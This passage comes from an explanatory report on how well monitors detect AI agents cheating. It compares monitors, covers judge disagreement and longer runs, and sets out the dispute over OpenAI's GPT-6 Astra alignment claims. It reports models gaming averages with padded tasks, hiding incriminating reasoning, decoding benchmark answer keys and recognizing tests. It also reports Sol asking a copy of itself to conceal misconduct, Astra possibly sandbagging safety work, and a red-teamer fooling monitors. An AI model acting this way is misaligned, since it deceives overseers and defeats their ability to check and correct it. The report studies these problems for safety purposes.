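Fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for exactly these cheats. In a further set of scripted runs, the agent used a trick that no rule or prompt named. It added unneeded orders to its list and completed them to raise the average. Gemini usually described these steps correctly but flagged none of the 30 examples as cheating. The small monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 examples in the larger repeat of this test, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

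Agreement between monitors does not prove that they are accurate, either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judge models from different companies agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. But on 25 cases that people had also labeled, most of them chosen for their difficulty, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. This sample understates the judges' ordinary accuracy, but decisions on disputed cases are also what can most easily change a reported rate.

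Longer runs make detection harder. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Because agents now work longer, detection could be getting worse on the longest tasks while it improves elsewhere.

Asking models whether they cheated does not reliably detect it. AISI found that models did not consistently admit cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheat. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

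Monitors inside companies have caught many real cases, but they can fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. This protection works only while models write down their plans.

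### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it its most aligned model. Besides the halved rate of serious flags, OpenAI's main evidence was a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

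METR had warned about such results in June. It took Sol's open misbehavior as a fairly reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect problems. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

By the formula at the start of this section, flags could have halved because the model misbehaved half as often, or because it misbehaved as often as before and the monitor caught half as much. OpenAI acknowledges that detection has probably become harder. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. AISI has also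 argued that newer models may become harder to monitor.

Some critics see Astra's better conduct as a warning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to OpenAI treating some of it as good news. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

The critics also argue that Astra recognizes tests. In about half of its runs on the new test, its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then tried to decode the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. But a test modeled on a widely publicized break-in strongly suggests that restraint will score well, and a model with the reward-seeking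 tendency seen in o3's training would therefore show restraint.

OpenAI's two results have different weaknesses. The new test records what the model does, so the drop from 48 percent to zero cannot come from less revealing reasoning, but it could come from the model recognizing the test. The 54,000 simulated tasks come from real work and should be harder to recognize, but that result depends on a monitor. If neither result reflects a real improvement, Astra must have recognized the test in one case and evaded the monitor in the other. That is possible, but a real improvement is a simpler explanation for both. Gray Swan's low rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra on private scenarios adds some independent support.

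The size of the improvement is less certain. Astra drew half as many serious flags as Sol, which is a better guide to ordinary work than its rate of zero on one contrived task, but milder misbehavior was about as common with both models. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Planted loopholes like those of Roth and colleagues could remove the uncertainty about monitors, because software records each use. They would not remove the uncertainty about whether the model recognized the test unless it also took the planted loophole for an ordinary part of its work.
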